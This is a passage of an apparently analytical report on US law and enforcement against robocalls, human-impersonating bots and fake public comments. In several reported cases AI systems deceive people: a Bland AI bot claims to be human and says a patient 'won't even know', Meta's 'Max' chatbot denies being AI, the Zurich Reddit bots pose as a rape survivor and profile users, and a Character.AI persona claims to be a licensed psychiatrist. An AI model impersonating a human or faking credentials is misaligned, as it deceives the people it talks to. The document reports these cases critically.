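1. The caller's phone company checks what it knows about the customer and the number.
2. It adds a digital signature with one of three levels of trust. "Full" means that it has verified both the customer and the customer's right to use the number. "Partial" means that it knows the customer but hasn't verified the number. "Gateway" is for unverified calls that come from outside the network, for example from abroad.
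3. The signature travels with the call through other companies' networks.
4. The recipient's phone company verifies the signature, which shows whether anyone has altered the number on the way.
5. That company's software uses the level of trust to help decide whether to put the call through, label it "spam likely" or block it.

The system authenticates the caller's number, not what the caller says, so a swindler who has properly registered a number can get the highest level of trust. It also depends on the phone company where the call originates being careful and honest. Lingo Telecom gave full trust to the 2024 calls that imitated President Biden's voice, although the displayed number belonged to somebody unconnected with the caller. The system works only on internet-based networks, which many smaller phone companies still don't use. In early 2026, only about 45% of call traffic carried a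 full signature.

Authentication has probably reduced spoofing. The Congressional Research Service reports that spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls fell by about 11% from 2021 to 2022, and says the system is credited with the decline. In the FCC's figures, complaints about false caller ID fell by 49% between 2021, when large phone companies had to adopt the system, and 2024, while complaints about sales calls to registered numbers fell by 25%. The larger drop in complaints about false caller ID is consistent with authentication working, although people may also have given up reporting it.

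Some of the deception may have moved to text messages, which the system doesn't cover. Americans received an average of 7.3 billion automated texts a month in 2021 and 19.2 billion in December 2023. In 2025 impostors contacted their victims most often by automated text.

### What the courts have left standing

The 1991 Act has survived several court challenges, one of which made it stricter. In 2015 Congress had exempted calls that collected debts owed to the federal government. Political consultants who wanted to robocall voters argued that the exemption violated free speech by favouring some messages over others, and that the whole ban on robocalls to mobile phones should therefore fall. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court agreed that the exemption was unconstitutional but struck down nothing else, so the consultants still couldn't make the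 calls.

*Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) weakened the law more. Noah Duguid had received texts from Facebook about attempts to log in to an account, although he didn't have one. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a system counts as an autodialer only if it uses a random or sequential number generator. The autodialer ban therefore doesn't cover equipment that only dials a stored list of customers. The ruling left in place the separate ban on artificial and recorded voices.

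Two court rulings in 2025 weakened the FCC. On January 24, a federal appeals court struck down an FCC rule that would have taken effect three days later, because the agency had exceeded its powers. The rule would have required separate consent for each seller. Without it, a website that compares insurance prices may collect a visitor's consent once and sell it to many companies, all of which then call. The FCC repealed the rule in July. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a case about junk faxes, the Supreme Court held that trial courts don't have to accept the FCC's interpretation of the Act.

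The FCC's interpretations fill many gaps in a law that Congress wrote before most people had mobile phones. The agency has treated text messages as calls since 2003. But in 2026 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ruled that texts are not "telephone calls" in private lawsuits over do-not-call violations (WilmerHale, *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls*, 2026). Companies that text people on the registry now have a defence in that circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

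The FCC kept its power to impose fines. In June 2026 the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold the agency's process for imposing them, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026). The case concerned privacy fines on wireless carriers, but the FCC uses the same process to fine robocallers.

### What the FCC changed in 2026

The FCC has also loosened some of its own rules. In 2024 it decided that anyone who replied "stop" to one automated message would withdraw consent to all robocalls and automated texts from that company. It repeatedly postponed this requirement, then voted unanimously in September 2026 to replace it before it had taken effect. Since November 25, companies have been allowed to treat an opt-out from payment reminders as applying only to those reminders. An opt-out from a marketing robocall still ends all telemarketing robocalls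 from that company.

The change helped consumers as well as business. Gayed (2026) points out in *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect* that the stricter rule would have cut off fraud alerts and security codes that people wanted. The FCC is also asking whether companies should have to offer a way to stop all their messages at once. The public was unlikely to notice the change, but the companies that send such messages certainly did. Culpepper's account of quiet politics predicts that business will have the most influence over decisions like this one.

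Other decisions in the autumn of 2026 pointed in different directions. In October the agency was considering a conservative group's request to loosen the rules on political robocalls, including those with AI-generated voices, before the midterm elections, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). In November it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers, as Phillips (2026) reports in *Fed up with robocalls?*

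The central ban on recorded calls without consent has lasted for almost 35 years, probably in part because of the private right of action. Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* reports that federal consumer protection suits reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of telemarketing disputes. That supports the prediction that a rule lasts longer when somebody profits from enforcing it, although lawyers prefer to sue companies they can find and that can pay.

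### The calls kept coming

The best-known figures on robocalls come from YouMail, a company that sells call-blocking software. It counts attempted robocalls to its own users and estimates the national total from them. On this measure, annual volume stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years, and was 52.5 billion in 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. The monthly figures don't suggest a great improvement since the TRACED Act either. Americans received 4.9 billion robocalls in February 2019, according to Techdirt's *Just $6,790 Of $208 Million In Robocall Fines Have Been Collected* (2019).

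Robocall volume dipped in late 2025 and early 2026. In July 2026, YouMail still put that year's volume roughly 13% below 2025's (*U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June*, 2026). But July's total of 4.35 billion was the highest in a year, according to ConsumerAffairs (*US robocall volume reaches one year high in July*, 2026). Telemarketing and suspected scams made up 49% of July's calls. Many robocalls are legal and useful, such as reminders of medical appointments and notices that a school is closed.

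Robocall complaints have changed far more than the number of calls. The FTC received 3.4 million complaints in the 2021 fiscal year and 1.1 million in 2024, a fall of 68%, while YouMail's call totals barely changed. Perhaps fewer of the calls were scams, or phones blocked more of them. People may also have stopped complaining, as Hartzog's account of habituation predicts. However, complaints rose to 1.6 million in 2025 although call volume was almost unchanged, so habituation can't be the only explanation.

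### Fines that robocallers don't pay

Between 2015 and early 2019 the FCC ordered robocallers and other telemarketers to pay $208.4 million but collected $6,790. The Wall Street Journal obtained these figures through a freedom of information request, according to Fox News' *The FCC has fined robocallers $208 million*. The FTC collected $121 million of the $1.5 billion that courts had awarded in its cases since 2004, according to IAPP's *FCC and FTC admit challenges to collecting penalties*. By early 2026 violators had paid nearly $400 million since the Do Not Call Registry began, according to Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026).

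The FCC's own record has hardly improved. It reports that neither it nor the Attorney General collected any penalties for robocall violations in 2024. The agency can't sue people who don't pay, so it has to refer their cases to the Justice Department, which often can't find them or has more urgent cases. The Justice Department actively pursued two of the nine cases that the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service.

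Even a successful lawsuit may bring in little money. In 2024, a company that had helped make billions of illegal robocalls agreed to a $10 million penalty, which is less than a cent per call. The government suspended the payment because the company couldn't afford it. In an older FTC case, a robocaller owed $2.2 million but had to pay only $65,000, according to Consumer Reports' *Rogues Gallery of Robocallers*.

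A real case shows how weak the deterrent is. In 2023 the FCC fined one man and three companies $116,156,250 for 9,763,599 illegal robocalls, according to Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor September 2023* (2023). The recordings claimed to be a public service announcement about the dangers of illegal robocalls, and could repeat for up to ten hours. The fine comes to

$116,156,250 ÷ 9,763,599 ≈ $11.90 per call

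This would ruin almost any robocaller who had to pay it. But the expected penalty per call is

E = f × q × c

where f is the fine per call, q is the chance that the FCC fines the caller, and c is the share of the fine that the government collects. The FCC's collection rate for 2015–2019 was $6,790 out of $208.4 million, or about 0.003%. Even if the FCC were certain to fine every illegal robocaller, the expected penalty would be about $0.0004, or one twenty-fifth of a cent per call. At the FTC's collection rate of about 8%, it would be 96 cents. If the chance of a fine were one in a hundred, those figures would fall to 0.0004 cents and about one cent.

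The FCC rate is an unreliable basis for predictions because two fines from 2018, of $120 million and $82 million, make up nearly all of the $208.4 million, and the government had had little time to collect them by early 2019. Still, the calculation shows why bigger fines alone achieve so little, since even a much larger fine has very little effect on someone who never pays. The TRACED Act increased the possible penalties, and in 2021 the FCC imposed a record $225 million fine for spoofed calls about health insurance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Imposes Record $225 Million Fine for Spoofed Health Insurance Robocalls* (2021). Two years later, the FCC had to refer that fine to the Justice Department for collection.

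### Why the law lasted and the calls continued

Robocalls are very cheap to make. Fifty years ago, the FCC reports, a long-distance call within the United States cost 25 to 50 cents a minute, and phone companies rounded up to the next minute. Wholesale calls to American mobile phones now cost less than a cent a minute from almost anywhere, and many companies bill in six-second increments. If most people hang up within six seconds, a million calls cost under $1,000, which a scammer can recover from a single victim.

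Some phone companies also make money from the calls. The FCC describes small internet-based firms that specialise in high volumes of very short calls, often operating from a virtual office with rented servers and hardly any staff. Larger companies along the route generally dislike this traffic, which uses their capacity and earns them little, but a robocaller needs only one company willing to put the calls onto the network.

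To trace a robocall, an industry group asks the recipient's phone company which company handed it the call, then asks that company the same question, and continues until it reaches the source or a dead end. About 90% of all robocalls appear to start in the United States, but a large share of the illegal ones, possibly most, come from abroad. Robocallers in both places use foreign phone companies to make tracing harder, and American law may not reach a foreign swindler even if investigators identify him.

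Regulators have had more success against the companies that carry the calls. In August 2025 the FCC removed nearly 1,400 of them from a database, and their removal requires other phone companies to refuse their traffic. But replacements are easy to set up, and the industry group identified 275 new internet-based phone companies in 2024. A Senate bill would make each company post a $100,000 bond before carrying calls, according to the Congressional Research Service. This looks more promising than raising fines again, because the government would have the money before a company broke the rules.

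This also helps explain why the law has lasted. The worst robocallers ignore it and would gain little from its repeal, so they have no need to wear it down in the way Olson's theory predicts of businesses with a lot at stake. Respectable companies have to obey it, and they have concentrated on the details of consent and the definition of an autodialer. Hardly anyone in politics wants to be known for defending robocalls.

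### Would there be more calls without the law?

A defender of the 1991 Act could argue that without it, the 52 billion calls a year might have been 200 billion. Nobody can rule this out, because the Act covers every state and leaves none for comparison. Calls have become so cheap that a large increase would have been likely under any law. The flat totals of recent years could mean that the rules are holding the number down, or that robocallers are running out of people who answer.

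The FTC reports that robocall complaints remain well below their 2017 peak and credits its own enforcement. The agency has an interest in saying so, and complaints have swung widely while call volume held steady, so they are a poor measure of enforcement's effect. Call volume after a crackdown is better evidence. The Congressional Research Service notes that call volume may fall when authorities stop a major scam or introduce a new countermeasure, but it often recovers as robocallers find ways around these measures. If so, enforcement reduces calls, but only while it continues.

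The most convincing evidence that the law has an effect comes from businesses that obey it. In each fiscal year from 2021 to 2025, between about 9,400 and 12,100 organisations consulted the Do Not Call Registry, and some paid for access. Most would have little reason to do this if the law didn't affect whom they called.

The furniture chain could play a recorded advertisement to every mobile phone in the country for less than a tenth of a cent per six-second call, but under the Act each call could cost it $500. The Act is therefore a lasting restriction on companies that can be found and made to pay, and it probably prevents an enormous number of calls. It does much less to deter swindlers abroad who use false numbers and never expect to pay a fine.

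## Bots that posed as people

Congress restricted robocalls mainly because they interrupted people. People who object to a bot posing as a person are more likely to mind the deception itself. Between 2015 and 2025 the public learned of four such deceptions, on a dating site, on social media, on the phone and on Reddit.

### Ashley Madison's fake women

Ashley Madison is a dating website for people who want affairs. In the summer of 2015, hackers published data on more than 36 million of its customers, along with company emails and source code. The journalist Annalee Newitz searched the code and found that the company had been running bots that posed as women. According to Gizmodo's *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots*, 70,529 of the 70,572 bot accounts were female. The bots had sent mail to about 20 million of the 31 million men in the database and started chats with about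 11 million, using opening lines such as "u busy?" and "anybody home? lol".

Soon after a man opened a free account, a woman seemed to take an interest in him, and he had to buy credits to reply. Internal documents linked 80% of first purchases to the bots, according to Fortune (2016). According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), staff built the profiles from the photographs and details of real members who had been inactive for at least a year, and there were 28,417 fake profiles in 2014. That number is lower than Newitz's, perhaps because it covers a single year.

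The FTC also concluded that customers had no way to tell a fake profile from a real one. Even with the leaked database, Newitz at first mistook records of bot activity for records of human activity, and estimated in an earlier article that only about 12,000 real women were active on the site. It took a crime to expose this deception, and the victims had good reason to keep quiet afterwards, because complaining meant admitting that they had been looking for an affair.

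In December 2016 Ashley Madison's owner settled with the FTC, 13 states and the District of Columbia, neither admitting nor denying the allegations. The settlement was for $17.5 million, but the company said it couldn't afford that and paid $1.66 million, according to Fortune's *Ashley Madison Site Owner Paid $1.66 Million to Settle FTC Case* (2016). The payment equaled about 13 days of the site's estimated 2015 US revenue of $47.4 million, or roughly $1.18 for each of the approximately 1.4 million Americans who had paid for its services since 2002.

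Only one of the FTC's five charges was about the fake women. The others concerned lax security, a security award the company had never won, and a $19 "Full Delete" service that didn't fully delete people's data. The FTC chairwoman's statement on the settlement was about the data breach, and Vermont's attorney general was the one who condemned the fake profiles. Customers were presumably also more concerned about the breach, since their families and employers could now look them up.

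The dates also weaken the case that backlash ended the bots. The company had shut them down in the United States, Canada and Australia in 2014, a year before the public knew about them, so the scandal can't have caused that withdrawal. Some Americans were still exchanging messages with bots based abroad until the company shut down the rest by late 2015. The scandal may have hastened that later shutdown.

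The settlement is still a binding restriction. It forbids the company to misrepresent its profiles again and runs for 20 years, with an outside security assessment every two years, according to the law firm Hunton. But it binds only that company, and the scandal produced no new law on dating bots. The FTC relied on its general power against deceptive business practices, which it had already used in 2014 against another dating company, JDI Dating. Ashley Madison survived, and in July 2016 it claimed more than 46 million members.

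### The election bots of 2016

After the 2016 presidential election, Americans learned that many of the accounts posting about it on Twitter were probably automated. Researchers at Oxford University collected about 19.4 million posts from the days before the vote and reported that bots supporting Donald Trump outnumbered those supporting Hillary Clinton by five to one, and that highly automated accounts produced close to 18% of the traffic. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018) repeats these findings as part of the case for a law.

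The findings are less certain than they sound. The researchers counted an account as highly automated if it tweeted at least 450 times with a relevant hashtag or mention during the study period. This threshold can include people who tweet obsessively and miss bots designed to stay below it. The study also measured how much the accounts posted, not how many voters they fooled.

Congress considered two main remedies, neither of which became law. The Honest Ads Act, a bipartisan bill of October 2017, would have extended rules for political advertising on television and radio to paid advertisements online. It would have done little about bots, because it didn't cover unpaid posts. Senator Dianne Feinstein's bill would have made social media companies disclose the bots on their platforms and barred campaigns from using bots for political advertising, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Siri*.

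### California's bot law

California State Senator Robert Hertzberg introduced SB 1001 in February 2018, nine days after the New York Times exposed a company that sold fake followers. Governor Jerry Brown signed it that September, and it took effect on July 1, 2019. It was the first American law of its kind. It fits the self-correction argument better than anything else in this history, because legislators were responding to deception by machines and passed the bill within two years of the 2016 election.

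The bill lost much of its force before it passed. The version that the Senate committee considered in April 2018 covered any bot used with intent to mislead people, whatever the subject. It would also have required platforms with at least 50 million monthly American visitors to let users report suspected bots, investigate each report within 72 hours, label or remove the bots they found, and report to the state's attorney general every two months. Legislators removed all of those requirements, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) states that the law imposes no duty on the service providers of online platforms.

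The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had campaigned for these changes and had a reasonable case. A platform with three days to judge an account would often find deletion easiest. Trolls could report activists they disliked, and a person wrongly labelled as a bot might have to give up anonymity to prove otherwise. But the amendments also removed the role of the platforms, the only ones in a position to find the bots. Users can't see an account's technical records, and prosecutors need a court order to see them.

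The final text is narrow in other ways. To break the law, someone has to do all of the following without disclosing the bot:

1. Use an automated online account whose actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person".
2. Intend to mislead somebody in California about the fact that it is artificial.
3. Do so in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the message.
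4. Aim to bring about a sale or purchase, or to influence a vote.

The third condition is odd because it may excuse a bot that lies only about being human. Suppose the furniture chain moves Anna from the phone to a chat window on its website, where she tells customers that she is a shop assistant and that a sofa costs $900. If the sofa does cost $900, Anna has lied about herself but arguably not about the content of the message, and the chain may have broken no law. The law firm Cooley suggested that deliberately using a convincing, unlabelled bot might be enough to prove that a company meant to impersonate a human. That would help prove the second condition but not obviously the third. The law probably doesn't cover Anna on the phone at all, because it applies only to online accounts.

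The law's ban covers any public-facing website or app, although EFF wrote that the law applies only to platforms with at least 10 million monthly American visitors. The text defines "online platform" that way, but the size threshold matters only in the clause that frees platforms from any duty.

### Seven years without a known prosecution

SB 1001 has no penalties of its own and no private right of action. Anyone enforcing it must use California's general law against unfair competition, under which public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can use that law only if they have lost money or property, which excludes voters, as well as shoppers who paid a fair price to a bot they took for a person. Stricke's *People v. Robots*, a law review guide to enforcing the act, concedes that an enforcement provision would make the act stronger.

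No public prosecutor is known to have brought a case under SB 1001. Private plaintiffs used the law to sue Noom, a weight-loss app, claiming that it had promised them human coaches and given them bots. The *Nichols v Noom Settlement agreement* (2022) records that in August 2021 the judge dismissed the part of the case based on the bot law. The customers won their settlement on other claims. Perkins Coie's *Do You Have to Disclose When Your Users Are Interacting* (2024) mentions the bot claim and then the settlement, worth $56 million, so readers could easily think that the bot law led to the payment.

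The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* shows that SB 1001 was still in force in May 2026, with the wording of its central section unchanged. The law has therefore outlasted the five years required of a durable rule, but it fails the test of enforcement because there is no known case of it being enforced. Its effect on behaviour is harder to judge, since nobody has compared California with a state that had no such law. By 2025 companies commonly identified their customer service bots as artificial. Some may have been obeying the law, as Cooley had advised clients in 2018 that a clear notice was the most straightforward way to avoid liability. They may also have found that customers put up with bots that were labelled as such.

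### Google Duplex and the ordinary phone bot

In May 2018, while SB 1001 was in the legislature, Google played recordings of Duplex, a new system that made phone calls on a user's behalf. In one it booked a haircut, and in another it called a restaurant. It said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the people who answered gave no sign of knowing they were talking to software. EFF called the recordings "at once unsettling and astounding". Many other commentators were appalled that Google's engineers had put in the hesitations on purpose.

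Google gave way within days and promised that Duplex would identify itself. This was the fastest correction of the four, and it involved no law. Nobody had lost any money, and the only people known to have been fooled were a few employees who answered the phone. But the promise depended on Google to carry it out, and Duplex identified itself inconsistently in early calls. Google also told the New York Times in 2019 that about a quarter of Duplex calls began with a human caller, so restaurant staff who expected a robot might hang up on a person.

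The outcry produced no rule that bound other companies, and undisclosed phone bots became easy to buy. In 2024, WIRED reporters tested a customer service bot from Bland AI. In a mock call from a dermatologist's office, they easily got it to claim that it was human, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) recounts. When they said a patient might be uncomfortable talking to an AI, the bot replied that she "won't even know she's talking to an AI agent".

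By then, talking to a machine on the phone was routine. ConverseNow, whose AI system takes phone orders for the pizza chain Domino's, has advertised that it processes "millions of live conversations each month". One caller, who said she had believed she was speaking directly to Domino's, sued ConverseNow under California's wiretapping law. She complained that an outside company had intercepted her call and could use what she said to improve its own products, a claim that did not depend on whether the voice had passed for human. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the court accepted her main arguments at an early stage.

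Duplex is a good example of a practice that society has come to accept. Google made Duplex identify itself as a bot, and the public stopped being shocked by other bots that pose as people. Some of this acceptance is harmless, because a pizza order goes much the same way whether a person or a bot takes it. It also fits Hartzog's account of how people get used to a technology.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

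Change My View is a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. In April 2025 its moderators announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had spent several months testing how well AI could persuade the forum's members. The researchers' accounts had posted more than 1,700 comments. In some of them the AI claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, a second AI model first guessed the target's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts.

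The members learned of this only because the researchers told the moderators after the experiment ended, and the moderators told everyone else. A political consultant running the same operation would have had no reason to disclose it.

The reaction was far angrier than any in the laboratory experiments on deception. Members said they had been used as test subjects without consent, on a forum whose rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication of the results. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal action. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that the public needed to know how persuasive such bots could be. Their public-interest argument has merit,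 but it does not explain why the AI had to pose as a rape survivor.

This case is probably the best evidence that machine deception can infuriate people even when nobody has died or lost money. The deception wasn't the only cause of the anger, since the profiling and the invented trauma would have offended people even if a human had done the writing. Still, much of the anger was clearly about having argued in good faith with a bot.

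In response to the anger, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher and said its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly. The researchers agreed not to publish. Within days, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company would start using outside services to check that some users were human. No legislature passed a law over the incident. The sanctions fell on academics who had identified themselves and had reputations to lose, and are unlikely to affect anyone who secretly runs persuasive bots for money.

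### Two California bills in one year

In 2025 the California legislature considered two bills that would require bots to identify themselves, and the bills' outcomes are the closest this field has to a controlled comparison.

AB 410 dealt almost entirely with deception and would have fixed most of the faults of SB 1001. It would have required any bot that a reasonable person could take for human, and that ran without human oversight, to say at the start that it was a bot, answer truthfully if asked, and avoid misleading people about it afterwards. It dropped SB 1001's requirement to prove an intent to deceive and its restriction to sales and votes. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation.

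The second and third duties mattered more than they might seem to. WIRED had tested one of Meta's celebrity chatbots, which played a cook called Max. Text on the screen identified it as AI, but when the reporters asked Max whether it was an AI, it answered, "I'm the real deal, baby!" and denied it again when they pressed. This may well comply with a rule that requires only a label.

The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) lists Microsoft among the bill's supporters and no known opponents. EFF had argued earlier that a blanket disclosure rule violated the constitutional right to free speech, since some bots only deliver words that a person wrote. The Assembly committee thought this debatable, because modern AI output is much further from any human author's words than the output of 2018's scripted bots. A Senate committee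 nonetheless held the bill back on August 29, 2025, without a vote on its merits, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), and the bill was still in committee in July 2026.

SB 243, the companion chatbot bill, went to the governor instead, and he signed it on October 13, 2025. It also contains a disclosure rule, but its supporters could cite a teenager's death. The National Law Review notes that it includes a private right of action, the enforcement tool SB 1001 lacked. Successful plaintiffs can collect at least $1,000 per violation plus their lawyers' fees, according to The Lyon Firm's *Undisclosed AI Chatbot Lawsuits*. The firm uses that page to advertise to potential clients, which is a small sign that the incentive to sue works.

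In the same year, the legislature passed SB 243, a disclosure bill prompted by deaths, and shelved AB 410, one prompted only by deception. One pair of bills can't prove much. AB 410 covered far more businesses, the committee that held it is responsible for costs, and some legislators may have thought that SB 243 made it less urgent. But the result is what you would expect if deception alone makes a weak political cause. AB 410 had little opposition and no scandal behind it, and hardly anyone noticed when it stalled.

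### Where the other disclosure rules came from

Utah passed its 2024 law mostly out of general caution. The law required businesses to disclose that a bot was AI if a customer asked, and it required people in licensed occupations, such as health care, to disclose their bots without being asked. Officials could impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation. In 2025 the legislature narrowed both duties. Businesses now have to disclose a bot only if a customer asks clearly, and licensed professionals have to volunteer the information only in high-risk conversations. This is an example of the erosion that Patashnik describes, and it happened quickly.

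Maine's 2025 law comes closer to a response to deception, though it has no famous victim. It forbids businesses to use a chatbot in a way that would lead a reasonable consumer to think it was human, unless they disclose that it isn't. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, is more like SB 243. It requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human, but it also requires a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide, and fear of suicides did more to drive the law than dislike of being fooled.

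Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is the broadest rule against bots that pose as people, and the one least influenced by public outrage. It requires companies to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission proposed the rule in April 2021 as part of a general scheme that sorted AI systems by risk. This was years before any scandal, when few people had ever had a convincing conversation with a machine. The Act became law in 2024, with Article 50 to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving existing systems more time to meet the article's separate duty to mark AI-generated content, but it did not propose changing the date for the chatbot rule.

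Public officials have also used much older laws against deceptive chatbots. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI, a service on which users create and talk to fictional characters. According to the law firm Dechert, one character, "Emilie", had allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and given a false licence number. The state relied on its law against practising medicine without a licence. The deception may be easier to prove under that law than under SB 1001, because the state doesn't have to show that anyone intended to sell something.

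Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the CHATBOT Act in Congress in March 2026. The bill would stop companies from implying that a bot holds a licence in fields such as health care, law or accounting (Alston & Bird, 2026).

Most of the official pressure still concerns children. In December 2025, attorneys general from more than 40 states and territories wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and disturbing conversations with minors, according to Thomson Reuters (2026). Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI features the suicides of a 13-year-old and a 14-year-old. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that the suit also accuses the company of failing to disclose that its bots could assure children they were real. In such cases, the deception reaches court because of the deaths.

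### Federal attempts to override state laws

Nearly all the American rules on bots are state laws, and Congress could cancel them with a single act. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Late in the year, its supporters tried and failed to attach an override to the annual defence bill.

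In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the state rules stay in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

The order called for the advisers to spare state laws that protect children, so a statute like SB 243 could survive at least in part, because much of it is about minors. The order made no such exception for SB 1001 and Maine's law, which protect adults from being fooled.

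## Fake comments, reviews and followers

Software can pose as a crowd as well as a single person. Astroturfing means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. Over the past decade, Americans have learned of fake comments in government consultations, fake followers on social media and fake reviews in online shops. A binding federal rule now punishes fake reviews with large fines, but no such rule covers fake comments to federal agencies, although the best-known case involved nearly 18 million of them.

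### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the FCC was preparing to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. Federal agencies normally have to publish proposed rule changes and let the public comment. This proposal drew more than 22 million comments, a record. Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, had found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

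The broadband industry had paid for about 8.5 million of the fake comments. According to Common Dreams (2021), the $4.2 million campaign ran through Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members include AT&T, Charter and Comcast. The campaign hired lead generators, marketing firms that collect people's contact details, to recruit real supporters by offering gift cards and entries in prize draws. Nearly all of these firms instead made up the responses and put real people's names on them without permission.

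The investigation found no evidence that the broadband companies were directly involved in the fraud or knew about it, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). But it also found that many of the comments gave the FCC "cover" for the repeal. Fake comments could provide that cover as well as real ones until someone checked whether they were genuine.

The other side also had fake comments. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that a single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million, and must have used software for nearly all of them. With millions of fakes on each side, the totals were useless as a measure of public opinion.

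The penalties came in two rounds. In 2021 three lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. In 2023 another three, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient, agreed to pay $615,000, as Insurance Journal reported. Spread over the industry's fake comments, this comes to

($4,400,000 + $615,000) ÷ 8,500,000 ≈ $0.59 per comment

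The penalties were slightly larger than the cost of the campaign, which was about 49 cents per fake comment. However, the hired firms paid them, while the companies that had funded the campaign got the repeal they wanted. Techdirt (2023) called the second round a "wrist slap" and complained that the attorney general's report had singled out the hired firms.

Several of those firms had also worked on unrelated campaigns, and their fraud produced more than a million fake comments in other rulemakings, according to a news story carried by myMotherLode. The first penalties came four years after the FCC's consultation, too late to affect its decision.

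### How federal agencies take comments now

Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Agencies do have to address the arguments in them. In theory, then, a million copies of a bad argument should count for no more than one, and an agency can ignore fake comments without investigating them.

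Journalists report comment totals as a measure of public feeling, and until recently anyone could inflate them. Regulations.gov, the federal website for comments, asked people who attached a file how many persons or entities their comment represented. It accepted any number up to 999,999 and added it to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026) report in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that they tested this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, and the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

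News reports that summer said 500,000 people had commented on a plan to change the rules for federal grants, but the website had posted fewer than 165,000 comments. Marcum and Haddad also found a maintenance order for one model of Airbus that showed 656,575 comments received but only four posted. They couldn't prove that anybody had inflated the number received, but could think of no other explanation.

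The General Services Administration, which runs the website, removed the question on September 4, 2026, less than two months after the problem was publicised by Marcum and Haddad, who don't know whether their work prompted the change. The change was useful and needed no law and little public anger, but the agency did not correct the old totals. It also does not address fake comments that people submit one at a time.

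Such fakes are still easy to submit, as a consultation on retirement savings showed that spring. The Labor Department had proposed a rule to help move Americans' retirement money into cryptocurrency and private equity. *Top Trump Priority Sees Wave of Support. There's Just One Catch* (Rashid, 2026) reports that nearly 12,000 comments in favour arrived between April 29 and May 5, all based on five templates and without email addresses or home towns. Some carried the names of dead people. The daughter of one of them, a former Foreign Service officer, called it "deeply disrespectful and dishonoring".

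Bloomberg, which uncovered the comments, tried to contact dozens of the supposed senders and found five cases in which the person or a relative denied sending one. These denials show that some comments were fake, but not how many. Bloomberg also asked more than two dozen of the rule's supporters who was behind the campaign, and none said they knew. Bloomberg concluded that astroturfing campaigns can cause a backlash and lead to investigations, but that "perpetrators are rarely punished" (quoted in Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning*, 2026).

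Nine years after the net neutrality comments, federal agencies still have no binding rule aimed at fake comments. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure but can't give them orders, was asking the public for information in autumn 2026.

### Campaigns that used AI tools

A comment campaign based on five templates is easy to spot once someone compares the texts. AI can make every comment different, which removes that clue.

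In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted on rules that would add fees to gas furnaces and water heaters. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 opposing this one. It rejected the rules 7 to 5.

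The Los Angeles Times revealed in February 2026 that the messages had come through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not say who paid for it. The article, reprinted as Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, says it isn't clear how the campaign used AI.

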